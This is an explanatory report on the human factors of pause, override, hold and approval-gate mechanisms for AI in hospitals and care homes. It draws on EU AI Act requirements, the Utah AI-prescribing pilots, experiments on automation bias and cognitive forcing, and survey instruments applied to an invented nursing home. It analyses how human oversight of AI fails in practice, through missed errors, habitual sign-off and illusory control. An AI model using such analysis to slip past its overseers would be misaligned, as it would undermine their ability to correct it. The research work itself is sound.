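# Human factors of pause and override mechanisms in care-setting AI: how to study the experience of staff and families

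## What pause and override mechanisms are, and why their users are studied

A pause or override mechanism is a control that lets a person stop an AI system or overrule its output. Hospitals, clinics, care homes and patients' own homes also have controls that work in the opposite direction, where the software blocks or delays something a person has asked for. The term "safety interlock" covers both directions. It means any built-in mechanism that blocks, delays or ends an action until a condition is met, such as the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. In care, the condition is more often a dose within limits, a signature or a usable sensor reading.

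Whether an interlock makes care safer depends on how people respond to it. A nurse can read a warning and change the dose, read it and go ahead, dismiss it unread, or avoid it altogether by doing the task some informal way (a workaround). The software may work the same way in all four cases, so researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, ask clinical staff, administrative staff and families whether a mechanism helps or hinders them, and compare the answers with what happens to patients. Much of their best evidence comes from older automation, such as prescribing alerts, because AI systems that act on their own in care are recent.

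### Who stops whom

The mechanisms are easiest to tell apart by direction. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Direction | Mechanism | Example in care | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops a person | Hard stop: a block that the user cannot pass alone | A prescribing system holds a daily order for a drug normally taken weekly until a pharmacist releases it | Doctors, pharmacists |
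| The system stops a person | Soft stop: a warning that the user can pass by confirming or giving a reason | A warning appears when a doctor orders two drugs that interact | Doctors |
| A person overrules the system | Override: a decision to proceed against, or to replace, what the system advises or has blocked | A triage nurse moves a patient up the queue after the AI has rated the case as minor | Nurses |
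| A person stops the system | Pause: a temporary suspension for one patient, one room or one ward | A care worker suspends a fall-detection camera while a daughter washes her father | Care staff, families |
| A person stops the system | Shutdown: switching the system off for a whole organisation, often called a kill switch | A hospital turns off its AI booking system and the clerks go back to the telephone | Managers, administrative staff |
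| The system waits for a person | Approval gate: a point the system cannot pass until a person signs off | An AI drafts insurance requests and sends none until a clerk approves it | Administrative staff |
| The system stops itself | Hand-back: the system suspends itself and returns the task to a person | An insulin system loses its glucose reading and returns the dosing to a child's parents | Patients, families |

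One event can fall into two rows. A doctor who proceeds past a soft stop has also made an override, and so has the triage nurse who rejects the AI's rating. A study has to state which kind of override it has counted, because a high count may be worrying when doctors are bypassing warnings meant to check them, but reassuring when nurses are checking the AI. Infusion pumps raise the same problem because they can have both hard and soft limits on a dose.

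The direction also affects how a mechanism fails. A block causes delay even when it is right, and does the most harm when it is wrong and the patient needs the drug immediately. An override or a pause depends on someone noticing a problem while the system appears to run normally. At an approval gate, people can start signing out of habit after a long run of sound outputs. This is an example of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A hand-back gives the task to someone who was not doing it a moment earlier. The transfer is safe only if that person knows enough about the situation to take over, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law.

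The people a system affects most may have no way to pause or override it. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays with no trained reader on site. They report that nobody tells patients an AI has read the image, and that patients have no formal way to ask for a clinician's check. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, sorted 6,514 posts from 14 medical communities on Reddit and found that human oversight was the most common concern, at 31.6%, just ahead of safety. Those communities include health workers and students as well as patients, though, and worrying about oversight in general differs from having experience with a particular control.

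### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes some of these controls a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. In *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect that class to include many diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms.

*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, covers the design of the system, which is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that supplies it. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.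 Reaching a safe state is the hard part on a ward, because if a system stops halfway through an infusion, somebody still has to give the rest of the drug.

*Article 26*, also from the European Commission's edition, requires the deployer, here the hospital or care home, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before bringing a high-risk system into the workplace. Deployers must also inform people when a system makes or assists decisions about them, but only for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's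 Annex III. Neither article gives a patient or a relative any control over the system.

These requirements do not yet bind hospitals. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. As the law stands in December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

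The rules for medical devices could change again. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and in those areas it may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate proposal to move the device rules to a part of Annex I where neither article applies directly. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a note from the law firm Taylor Wessing, treated that move as still undecided in the middle of the year.

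### Why a working stop button proves little

Engineers can quickly test whether a stop button halts a system, but whether a nurse will press it on a night shift depends on the nurse, the ward and the manager. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. People overlook wrong outputs, or notice them but fail to intervene effectively. Organisations can also make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the means to do so. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure because it leaves an illusion of control.

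Suppose, hypothetically, that nurses notice 70% of a system's harmful outputs, know in 80% of those cases that they are allowed to stop the system, and act in time in 90% of the cases where they know. They would then use the stop button in time for only about half of the harmful outputs (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5), even if the button worked every time in a bench test.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no measure of effectiveness. Technical standards might supply one, and their delay was one reason for the postponement. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right measure, but a demanding one, because inspecting the controls cannot show that reduction. Dennstädt and colleagues focus on training, arguing that clinicians cannot effectively override a system unless they understand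 its capabilities, limits and likely errors. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations. Their guide assumed the August 2026 deadline, so hospitals now have more time for that training.

### An approval gate that loosens: the Utah pilot

An approval gate is already used for live prescriptions in the United States. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that Utah had cleared an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes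 certain rules for the company for twelve months and explicitly gives no endorsement.

Strictly speaking, only the first stage is an approval gate. From the 101st patient on, the physician reads the AI's decision after it has been made, and so can correct a mistake but can no longer hold the prescription back. In the third stage, no physician reviews prescriptions outside the sample. Gaube and colleagues would call reviewing a weekly sample systemic oversight, because it works on accumulated cases and protects future patients.

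The patient counts also limit how much the gate can reveal. If a physician finds no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the standard 95% bound of three divided by the number of cases. After 500 prescriptions with no serious error, the bound falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume the physician catches every error. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a local news report, patients need no in-person visit, so the physician presumably relies on the information the platform has collected. The pilot could measure how closely physicians read the ninetieth prescription after 89 sound ones, and the case for loosening the gate depends partly on the result.

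An earlier Utah pilot has a similar design with different numbers. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10% at random. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote a letter strongly recommending suspension of the pilot, which had been running since January 2026. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board members could not pause the pilot themselves, so they had to write to the office that ran it.

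### What studies in primary care have left out

If clinicians are the safeguard, studies of clinical AI should record what clinicians do with its output. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to June 2025 for primary care studies that compared AI decision support with usual care or older software. They found eleven, four of which were experiments. In all eleven, the AI was meant to support clinicians rather than replace them, but none of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it.

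Only two of the eleven studies specified safety outcomes in advance, and the safety information reported was mostly about technical malfunctions and patient-reported side effects. Six studies gave the number of clinicians, but four of those included no other information about them. One system, which is directly relevant to interlocks, predicted which shingles vaccination reminders clinicians were unlikely to act on and suppressed them. Such software may spare doctors useless interruptions, but it may also hide a reminder that a patient needed.

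The review covers one branch of medicine, and its evidence is weak throughout, with a high risk of bias in every experiment and a serious or critical risk in the other studies. Its eleven studies do not include the Kenyan studies of AI Consult, a decision-support tool for clinicians. Even so, the lack of override counts is a practical problem. When an AI tool fails to improve patients' health and nobody has counted overrides, a reader cannot tell whether the advice was poor, which calls for a better model, or whether clinicians ignored good advice, which calls for a different way of presenting the model's output.

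### An invented nursing home

An invented nursing home serves as the shared example for the study methods. Its AI checks 500 medication doses a day and holds 2% of them, or ten a day and about 3,650 a year. A nurse can override a hold by entering a reason, so the hold is a soft stop. The manager can pause the system. The resident's family receives a notice of each hold and can ask for a review.

Nurses, managers and families experience the same ten daily holds differently. Each hold interrupts a nurse in the middle of a medication round. The manager may go a year without using the pause, then need it within minutes on a night at home. If 50 residents shared the doses equally, each family would receive a notice every five days on average, often with no way to know whether the hold prevented a mistake or delayed a painkiller. Families are the only group that can question a hold but not change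 it, because their request for review neither releases the dose nor stops the system.

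## Defining supportive, obstructive, intuitive and burdensome, and choosing questionnaires

A nurse, a manager and a resident's daughter could all say they are "fairly satisfied" with the nursing home's medication holds and mean different things. Researchers can tell these meanings apart only if they define their terms before writing any questions.

A mechanism is supportive if it helps a person do what they are already trying to do. A nurse might say, "It caught the second dose before I did." An observer would see her read the reason for the hold, check the chart, and then change the dose or ring the pharmacist.

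A mechanism is obstructive if it blocks or delays something the person is trying to do and believes to be right. For example, a nurse would say that a resident was in pain and she could not give the tablet. An observer would see the medication round stop while she looks for a colleague, or see her use a workaround, such as taking the tablet from another resident's supply. Some obstruction is deliberate, as when a hard stop blocks a tenfold overdose because the nurse typed an extra zero. A high rating for obstruction therefore does not prove that the stop was wrong.

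A mechanism is intuitive if a person can work out without instruction what has stopped and what to do next. Participants tend to say little about this when it goes well ("I just pressed it"), so observation matters more here. The observer looks for whether the person gets it right on the first attempt, without hunting through menus.

A mechanism is burdensome if it takes more time, attention or worry than the person can comfortably spare, usually because the demand repeats. "One is fine, but this is the sixth today" is a typical complaint. An observer would see rounds finish late and other tasks delayed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, produced this burden in workshops where psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every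 answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The task closely resembles an approval gate, although grading is very different from nursing.

### Why the four judgements do not form one scale

Supportive, obstructive, intuitive and burdensome each need their own question, because a mechanism can be several of these at once. The box where a nurse types her reason for an override is intuitive because it is easy to understand, but it may also be burdensome. If it takes 40 seconds to fill in, ten holds a day take nearly seven minutes. A hold on a sedative can obstruct a nurse who knows the resident needs the drug, and support a daughter who has worried for months about over-sedation. "Supportive" and "obstructive" are not opposites, since even a correct hold delays the round.

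Ratings of different qualities can change independently, which researchers can see only if they collect them separately. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people an AI adviser for planning meals with diabetes and asked for ratings before and after. Among the 18 people who received written explanations, the average rating for reliability rose from 4.7 to 5.6, and the rating for complexity rose from 5.1 to 5.8. Satisfaction hardly changed. If the researchers had asked only about satisfaction, they would have missed both the improvement in perceived reliability and the drawback of greater perceived complexity.

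### Experience and protection

None of the four judgements shows whether residents are safer. A mechanism is protective if residents come to less harm with it than without it, counting any harm from the delays it causes. Researchers need case reviews, simulated errors or trials to establish this. The table classifies mechanisms by both protection and experience, using invented examples from the nursing home.

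| | Protective | Not protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked** | Nurses welcome holds on duplicate doses, and the holds prevent duplicates. Keep them. | Families value the notices, but the holds catch nothing that nurses would have missed. Nobody complains, so the fault can last for years. |
| **Disliked** | Nurses resent typing a reason, but typing it makes them notice wrong doses. Reduce the effort and keep the check. | The AI mostly holds correct doses, and nurses dismiss the warnings unread. Redesign or remove them. |

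A satisfaction survey cannot distinguish the left column from the right, and self-reported reliance is only a rough guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

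The idea that people dislike the designs that protect them draws heavily on an online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested cognitive forcing, which is designing a task to make a person stop and think before accepting an answer. Medicine already used such designs, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs. When applied to AI advice, cognitive forcing works as a safety interlock on the suggestion.

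The 199 participants, all adults in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and, in one version, a statement of its confidence. In the three forcing designs, participants clicked a button to see the suggestion, made their own choice first and could then revise it, or waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored questions per design, three of which came with a wrong suggestion. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5.

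| Measure | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
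| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

With forcing, the share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion more than tripled. People with forcing still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference compared with simple explanations.

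Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but their average ratings support a weaker claim. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than simple explanations, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance, and the difficulty ratings were almost identical. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any rating. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Causation could partly run the other way, since someone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

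The averages also concealed that dislike of forcing was concentrated among the people who gained most from it. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the high-scoring half, forcing cut the rate of following wrong choices from 77% to 57% but significantly lowered trust and preference. In the low-scoring half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant, and the ratings did not fall.

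### What later experiments found

More recent studies with clinicians have not reliably reproduced the protective effect. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. In the last ten cases, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the session, so the problem was that some of them gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

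Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 as the system went from nearly reliable to always wrong. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline in reliability without being asked. The last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so it is unclear how much the AI's answers alone affected the final result. Still, a manager who looked only at the trust scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

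A randomised trial with 70 physicians found no benefit from having doctors give their opinion before the AI, and little dislike of doing so. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a diagnostic assistant on GPT-4 that compared the doctor's reasoning with its own. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, but the difference was not significant. With conventional resources, they scored 75%. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. At least 96% of each group enjoyed using the tool. Because the AI alone scored 87%, doctors had few AI errors to resist, so the trial is a better test of whether they accept such a design than of whether it protects patients.

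Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. In the meal-planning study by Chen and colleagues, asking users to state their own confidence increased their engagement but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which showing part of an explanation reduced overreliance compared with showing none, but worked less well than showing all of it.

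The mismatch between ratings and results reappeared in one large comparison. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Overreliance was lowest among people who answered questions about the plan's assumptions, but those who answered both these and a set of "what if" questions gave the highest ratings for helpfulness. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence that the assumption questions worked is weak, because overreliance was clearly lower than with the "what if" questions but not clearly lower than with no questions. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were also associated with less accurate feedback than no questions.

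A lighter approach is to tell users when to check the advice more carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These cues didn't require physicians to wait or answer extra questions. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

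The nursing home therefore has to measure experience and protection separately, in its own setting. Complaints about its holds are not evidence that the holds work, and making nurses decide first may not protect residents.

### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, measures how usable people find a whole system. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. Researchers score it by subtracting 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracting each even-numbered answer from 5, adding the ten results and multiplying by 2.5. The total runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. Researchers often quote 68 as the average across many products.

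Here are two invented nurses rating the medication holds, with the points for each answer in brackets.

| Statement, shortened | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it frequently | 2 (1) | 5 (4) |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 2 (3) | 1 (4) |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 (4) | 3 (2) |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 (4) | 3 (2) |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | 2 (3) | 2 (3) |
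| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 (4) | 3 (2) |
| 8. Very cumbersome | 4 (1) | 1 (4) |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |
| 10. Needed to learn a lot first | 1 (4) | 2 (3) |
| **Total points × 2.5** | **30 × 2.5 = 75** | **30 × 2.5 = 75** |

Nurse A finds the holds intuitive but burdensome, and needs fewer or quicker ones. Nurse B likes the holds but is less sure how they work, and needs clearer instructions. Although their needs differ, both nurses have the same fairly good score of 75.

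The SUS suits stops poorly in other ways. It makes little sense for people to agree that they would like to use an emergency pause "frequently", the same statement Buçinca and colleagues used to measure preference. No item covers whether a hold was right or whether the medicine arrived late. Studies in care also tend to use the scale for ordinary software. *From Insights to Interface* (Arun, Dahlem and colleagues, 2025) reports SUS scores from five ophthalmologists who tried a mock-up with simulated AI suggestions. The mean was 82.5, which counts as excellent. The doctor with the highest score, 90, also complained about repeated suggestions, irrelevant data fields, an unlabelled overlay and an unexplained measurement. With five users, the complaints are more useful than the mean, and neither validates the SUS as a measure of stops.

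### Raw NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed for aviation, measures the workload of a task. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The original method weights these ratings by their importance to the respondent. The raw version, shorter and common in practice, is their mean.

Suppose a nurse finishes a round with three holds and rates mental demand 40, physical demand 10, time pressure 85, performance 20, effort 45 and frustration 70. The ratings add up to 270, and dividing by six gives a score of 45. The performance scale is easy to misread because it runs from perfect (0) to failure (100). If she had marked 80 for performance, thinking that high meant good, her score would have been 55.

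Ghosh and colleagues used a shortened version that uses ratings from 1 to 5 and omits physical demand. The omission is reasonable for people at a desk, but a nurse may have to walk the length of a building to resolve a hold. Omitting physical demand would raise her score from 45 to 52, so researchers should not compare results across versions.

The index does not separate useful effort from wasted effort. Reading a warning carefully takes concentration, so a hold that everybody dismisses unread could score better than one that makes nurses think. The wording also has to name the task, because people will rate "the 8 o'clock round" and "dealing with the hold" differently. Hoonakker and colleagues tested the index with intensive-care nurses in 2011 and found it a reliable and valid measure of their workload. That is encouraging for its use with staff, but it is little evidence that the index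 works for a relative reading a notice at home.

### Trust in automation

A widely used trust scale, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements rated from 1 to 7. The first five express distrust, so researchers reverse them by subtracting each answer from 8, then average all 12. A high score means high trust, which is desirable only if the system deserves it. The scale also does not specify which part of the system the person trusts, and a nurse may trust the AI to read a chart but doubt that the pause button works.

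*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a physician's belief that a system is reliable, and reliance is the use of its advice. Reliance is appropriate when it matches the advice's accuracy. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance and whether it is appropriate requires a record of what people did and whether the AI was right.

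A questionnaire can be highly consistent and still be a poor guide to whether a nurse will override bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. They answered three questions about trust, transparency and their likelihood of acting on the advice. The three answers agreed closely with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was between 0.87 and 0.96). Participants gave wrong recommendations lower scores, by about 0.8 points out of 7, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748).

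*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports trust more usefully, by tabulating it against whether the AI was correct. For an AI that could use tools, 23.9% of cases counted as over-reliance. The nursing home could do the same for a sample of holds after a pharmacist has reviewed them.

### Acceptability and feasibility

Weiner and colleagues published short measures of acceptability and feasibility in 2017, with four statements each. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The acceptability statements are about whether they approve of, like or welcome something, and the feasibility statements are about whether it seems possible or easy to carry out. Each measure's score is the mean of its four answers.

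Weiner and colleagues tested the measures with mental health counsellors who read descriptions of treatments. Such ratings capture a first reaction, which is useful before a care home installs a system, but they may miss how opinions change with use. A nurse can approve of medication holds in principle and still resent a hold that delays her at the end of a double shift. Feasibility also means something different to a manager who has to staff the system than to a relative who only receives its notices.

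### When to ask

Right after a hold, a nurse can still remember what she was doing and whether the reason for the hold made sense. At that point, it is enough to ask her whether the hold helped and whether it delayed something the resident needed. Asking after every hold would double the interruptions. Asking after a random one in ten holds gives about 90 answers in three months. The selection has to be random because nurses who choose when to answer may do so mainly when they are angry.

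The NASA-TLX is better given at the end of a shift or round, because burden builds up over several holds. The SUS and the acceptability measure can wait until people know the system, since early enthusiasm may fade. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of doctors open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after a session of about an hour, but this is little evidence of how they would feel after six months. The people who disliked the system most may have left by then, so the study should also survey those who left. Questionnaires are a poor way to detect alert fatigue, which is easier to see in system logs.

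Even an answer given immediately after an event partly reflects earlier events. Choudhury and colleagues found that trust in one recommendation correlated with trust in the previous one. Trust also fell by about half a point over the 21 cases, although only one of the two sets showed a clear decline. Researchers should therefore record how many holds a nurse has already encountered that day.

### Whose answers can be compared

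Averaging scores across people can hide as much as adding them up across questions. If five nurses score the holds at 90 and five at 40, the mean is 65, which is close to the usual SUS average but 25 points from any nurse's score. The low scores may come from night staff who can't reach a pharmacist. Reports should show the spread of scores and the answers to individual questions, by role and shift.

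Comparing staff with families is harder. A nurse who rates the system "easy to use" is rating a screen and an override button, while a daughter is rating a message on her phone. Relatives may also soften their criticism because the home is still looking after their parent. If nurses average 70 and families 80, the gap may reflect these differences rather than a better experience for families. Statisticians can test whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups (measurement invariance), but the test usually needs a few hundred respondents per group, and the home has about 50 families.

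A small study can compare each group with its own earlier answers instead. It can also ask everyone to rate the same short description of a fictional hold, which shows whether one group rates more generously. Scales written for families avoid some of the problem, but their scores cannot be compared with the nurses'.

### Indicators for the nursing home

For a three-month study, the home could choose one indicator for each judgement in each group. Nurses, managers and relatives should agree the thresholds before anyone collects data, because once they have seen the results they may be tempted to call any outcome acceptable. The thresholds here are illustrations, and small samples make some estimates imprecise. If 40 of 50 relatives (80%) understand a notice, the share among future families could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

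| Judgement | Nurses | Managers | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supportive** | After at least half of the sampled holds, the nurse names information in the hold that she used | The hold records lead to at least one documented change in prescribing or staffing | At least 70% agree that the notices help them understand their relative's medicines |
| **Obstructive** | Of the held doses that prove correct, no more than 5% reach the resident over 30 minutes late | Nurses call a manager before proceeding on no more than two holds a month | No more than 10% report a delay that nobody explained to them |
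| **Intuitive** | At least 90% can say without help how to override a hold | Every on-call manager can say without help how to pause and restart the system | At least 80% can tell from a notice whether their relative received the dose |
| **Burdensome** | The median raw NASA-TLX score for a round is no more than 10 points above its level before the holds began | Queries about holds take no more than one hour a week | No more than 15% ask for fewer notices |

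## Mapping the work and observing what staff do when a system stops

The nursing home's indicators can show that too many correct doses arrive late, but not why. The nurse may have failed to reach a pharmacist, or she may have believed that only the manager could release the dose. To find out, researchers first describe how staff are meant to handle a hold, so that they have something to compare the real work with. Then they watch the work and ask people about it.

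### Mapping the work system

Researchers in health care often begin with SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, a model that dates from 2006. In the version that NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference and work system explorer* (2022) sets out, the work system influences how people do the work, which in turn shapes the outcomes. A first map of the nursing home's work system could look like this:

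- **People:** two nurses on the evening shift, the residents, an on-call manager, a pharmacist who leaves at six, and a receptionist who takes relatives' calls about holds.
- **Tasks:** the medication round, call bells, and phone calls to doctors and families.
- **Tools:** the AI, the electronic chart, the medication cart with its screen, and the telephone.
- **Setting:** a long corridor, narrow doors and a weak wireless signal at one end.
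- **Organisation:** the override policy, staffing levels, the induction for agency nurses, and how managers treat a nurse who has made a mistake.

Problems often come from combinations. A narrow door is harmless until the home buys a cart that does not fit through it.

Researchers can fill in the same headings before a system arrives. *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* reports how staff at a large South Korean hospital expected a machine-learning tool for ordering surgical blood to affect their work. Such expectations help with planning, but staff cannot yet describe the workarounds they will invent once they use the system.

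The next step is to map the prescribed procedure. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied nurses who used electronic medication records in two Australian hospitals. They drew a map for each hospital from its medication policies, training sessions and advice from the staff who had introduced the system. During observation, they could then mark each point where a nurse departed from the map and ask the nurse about it.

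### One medication hold, step by step

Suppose a resident is due a painkiller every six hours. On Saturday a day nurse gives it at 2 pm but doesn't enter it in the chart until 5 pm. At 8 pm the AI calculates that only three hours have passed and holds the next dose. The nurse on duty is from an agency. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | What happens | Who has authority | Minutes | Who bears the delay |
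|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The nurse scans the tablet and sees the hold | The nurse | 1 | The resident |
| **Understand** | She reads "last dose 5 pm", but the resident says he had it after lunch | The nurse, though only the day nurse knows the real time | 6 | The resident, who is in pain |
| **Decide** | She phones the manager for permission, and the manager phones the day nurse | The nurse, under the home's policy; she thinks it is the manager | 9 | The resident, and two people at home |
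| **Act** | She types a reason and gives the tablet | The nurse | 1 | The resident |
| **Resume** | She finds her place in the round | The nurse | 2 | Twelve residents still waiting |
| **Record** | The day nurse corrects the chart the next morning | The day nurse | 3 | The day nurse, and a daughter waiting for an explanation |

The resident gets his tablet 17 minutes late, which is within the home's 30-minute threshold, so this hold would count as acceptable under the home's indicator for obstruction. The twelve residents behind him each wait an extra 19 minutes, almost four hours in total, and no indicator covers that delay.

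Nurses complain about typing reasons, but the table shows that a shorter form would save less than one of the 19 minutes. Telling agency nurses that they can override a hold themselves could save most of the nine minutes spent on the phone. The map therefore has to record both who has authority under the policy and whom people actually ask.

A hand-back needs to be mapped in extra detail at the start, because the machine begins it. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, a guidance page for healthcare, lists what designers have to decide: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over and how. Its example is an imagined insulin pump in intensive care that predicts it will lose control of a patient's blood sugar. The pump alerts the nurse to take over, and the nurse can review its past dosing and its forecast. In a nursing home at night, deciding whom to hand over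 to may be the hardest part, since the only nurse could be busy with another resident.

### Choosing whom to watch and interview

Night shifts take longer to study because fewer holds happen then. If five of the home's ten daily holds happen in the morning, four in the evening and one at night, an observer who catches every hold can see ten in two mornings but needs ten nights to see as many. Many studies therefore include little or no night work. Only 12 of the 91 shifts that Debono's team observed were nights. For *The work system of prehospital medication administration*, observers spent 114 hours with ambulance crews, all in the daytime on weekdays. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* is a better precedent for a nursing home. It draws on 150 hours of observation across morning, afternoon and night shifts in four homes in New York State.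 A study that leaves out nights would miss the holds that nurses handle with no pharmacist in the building and few colleagues to ask.

Observing agency nurses shows whether a control makes sense to someone who missed the training and does not know the local habits. New starters notice steps that others have stopped seeing. Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues (2026), in *Distant Presence*, a study of digital monitoring in Swedish dementia care, included only people with at least two years' experience in the field. They acknowledge that short-term and new staff make up a substantial share of the workforce, and that their study cannot show how these people learn to handle alarms.

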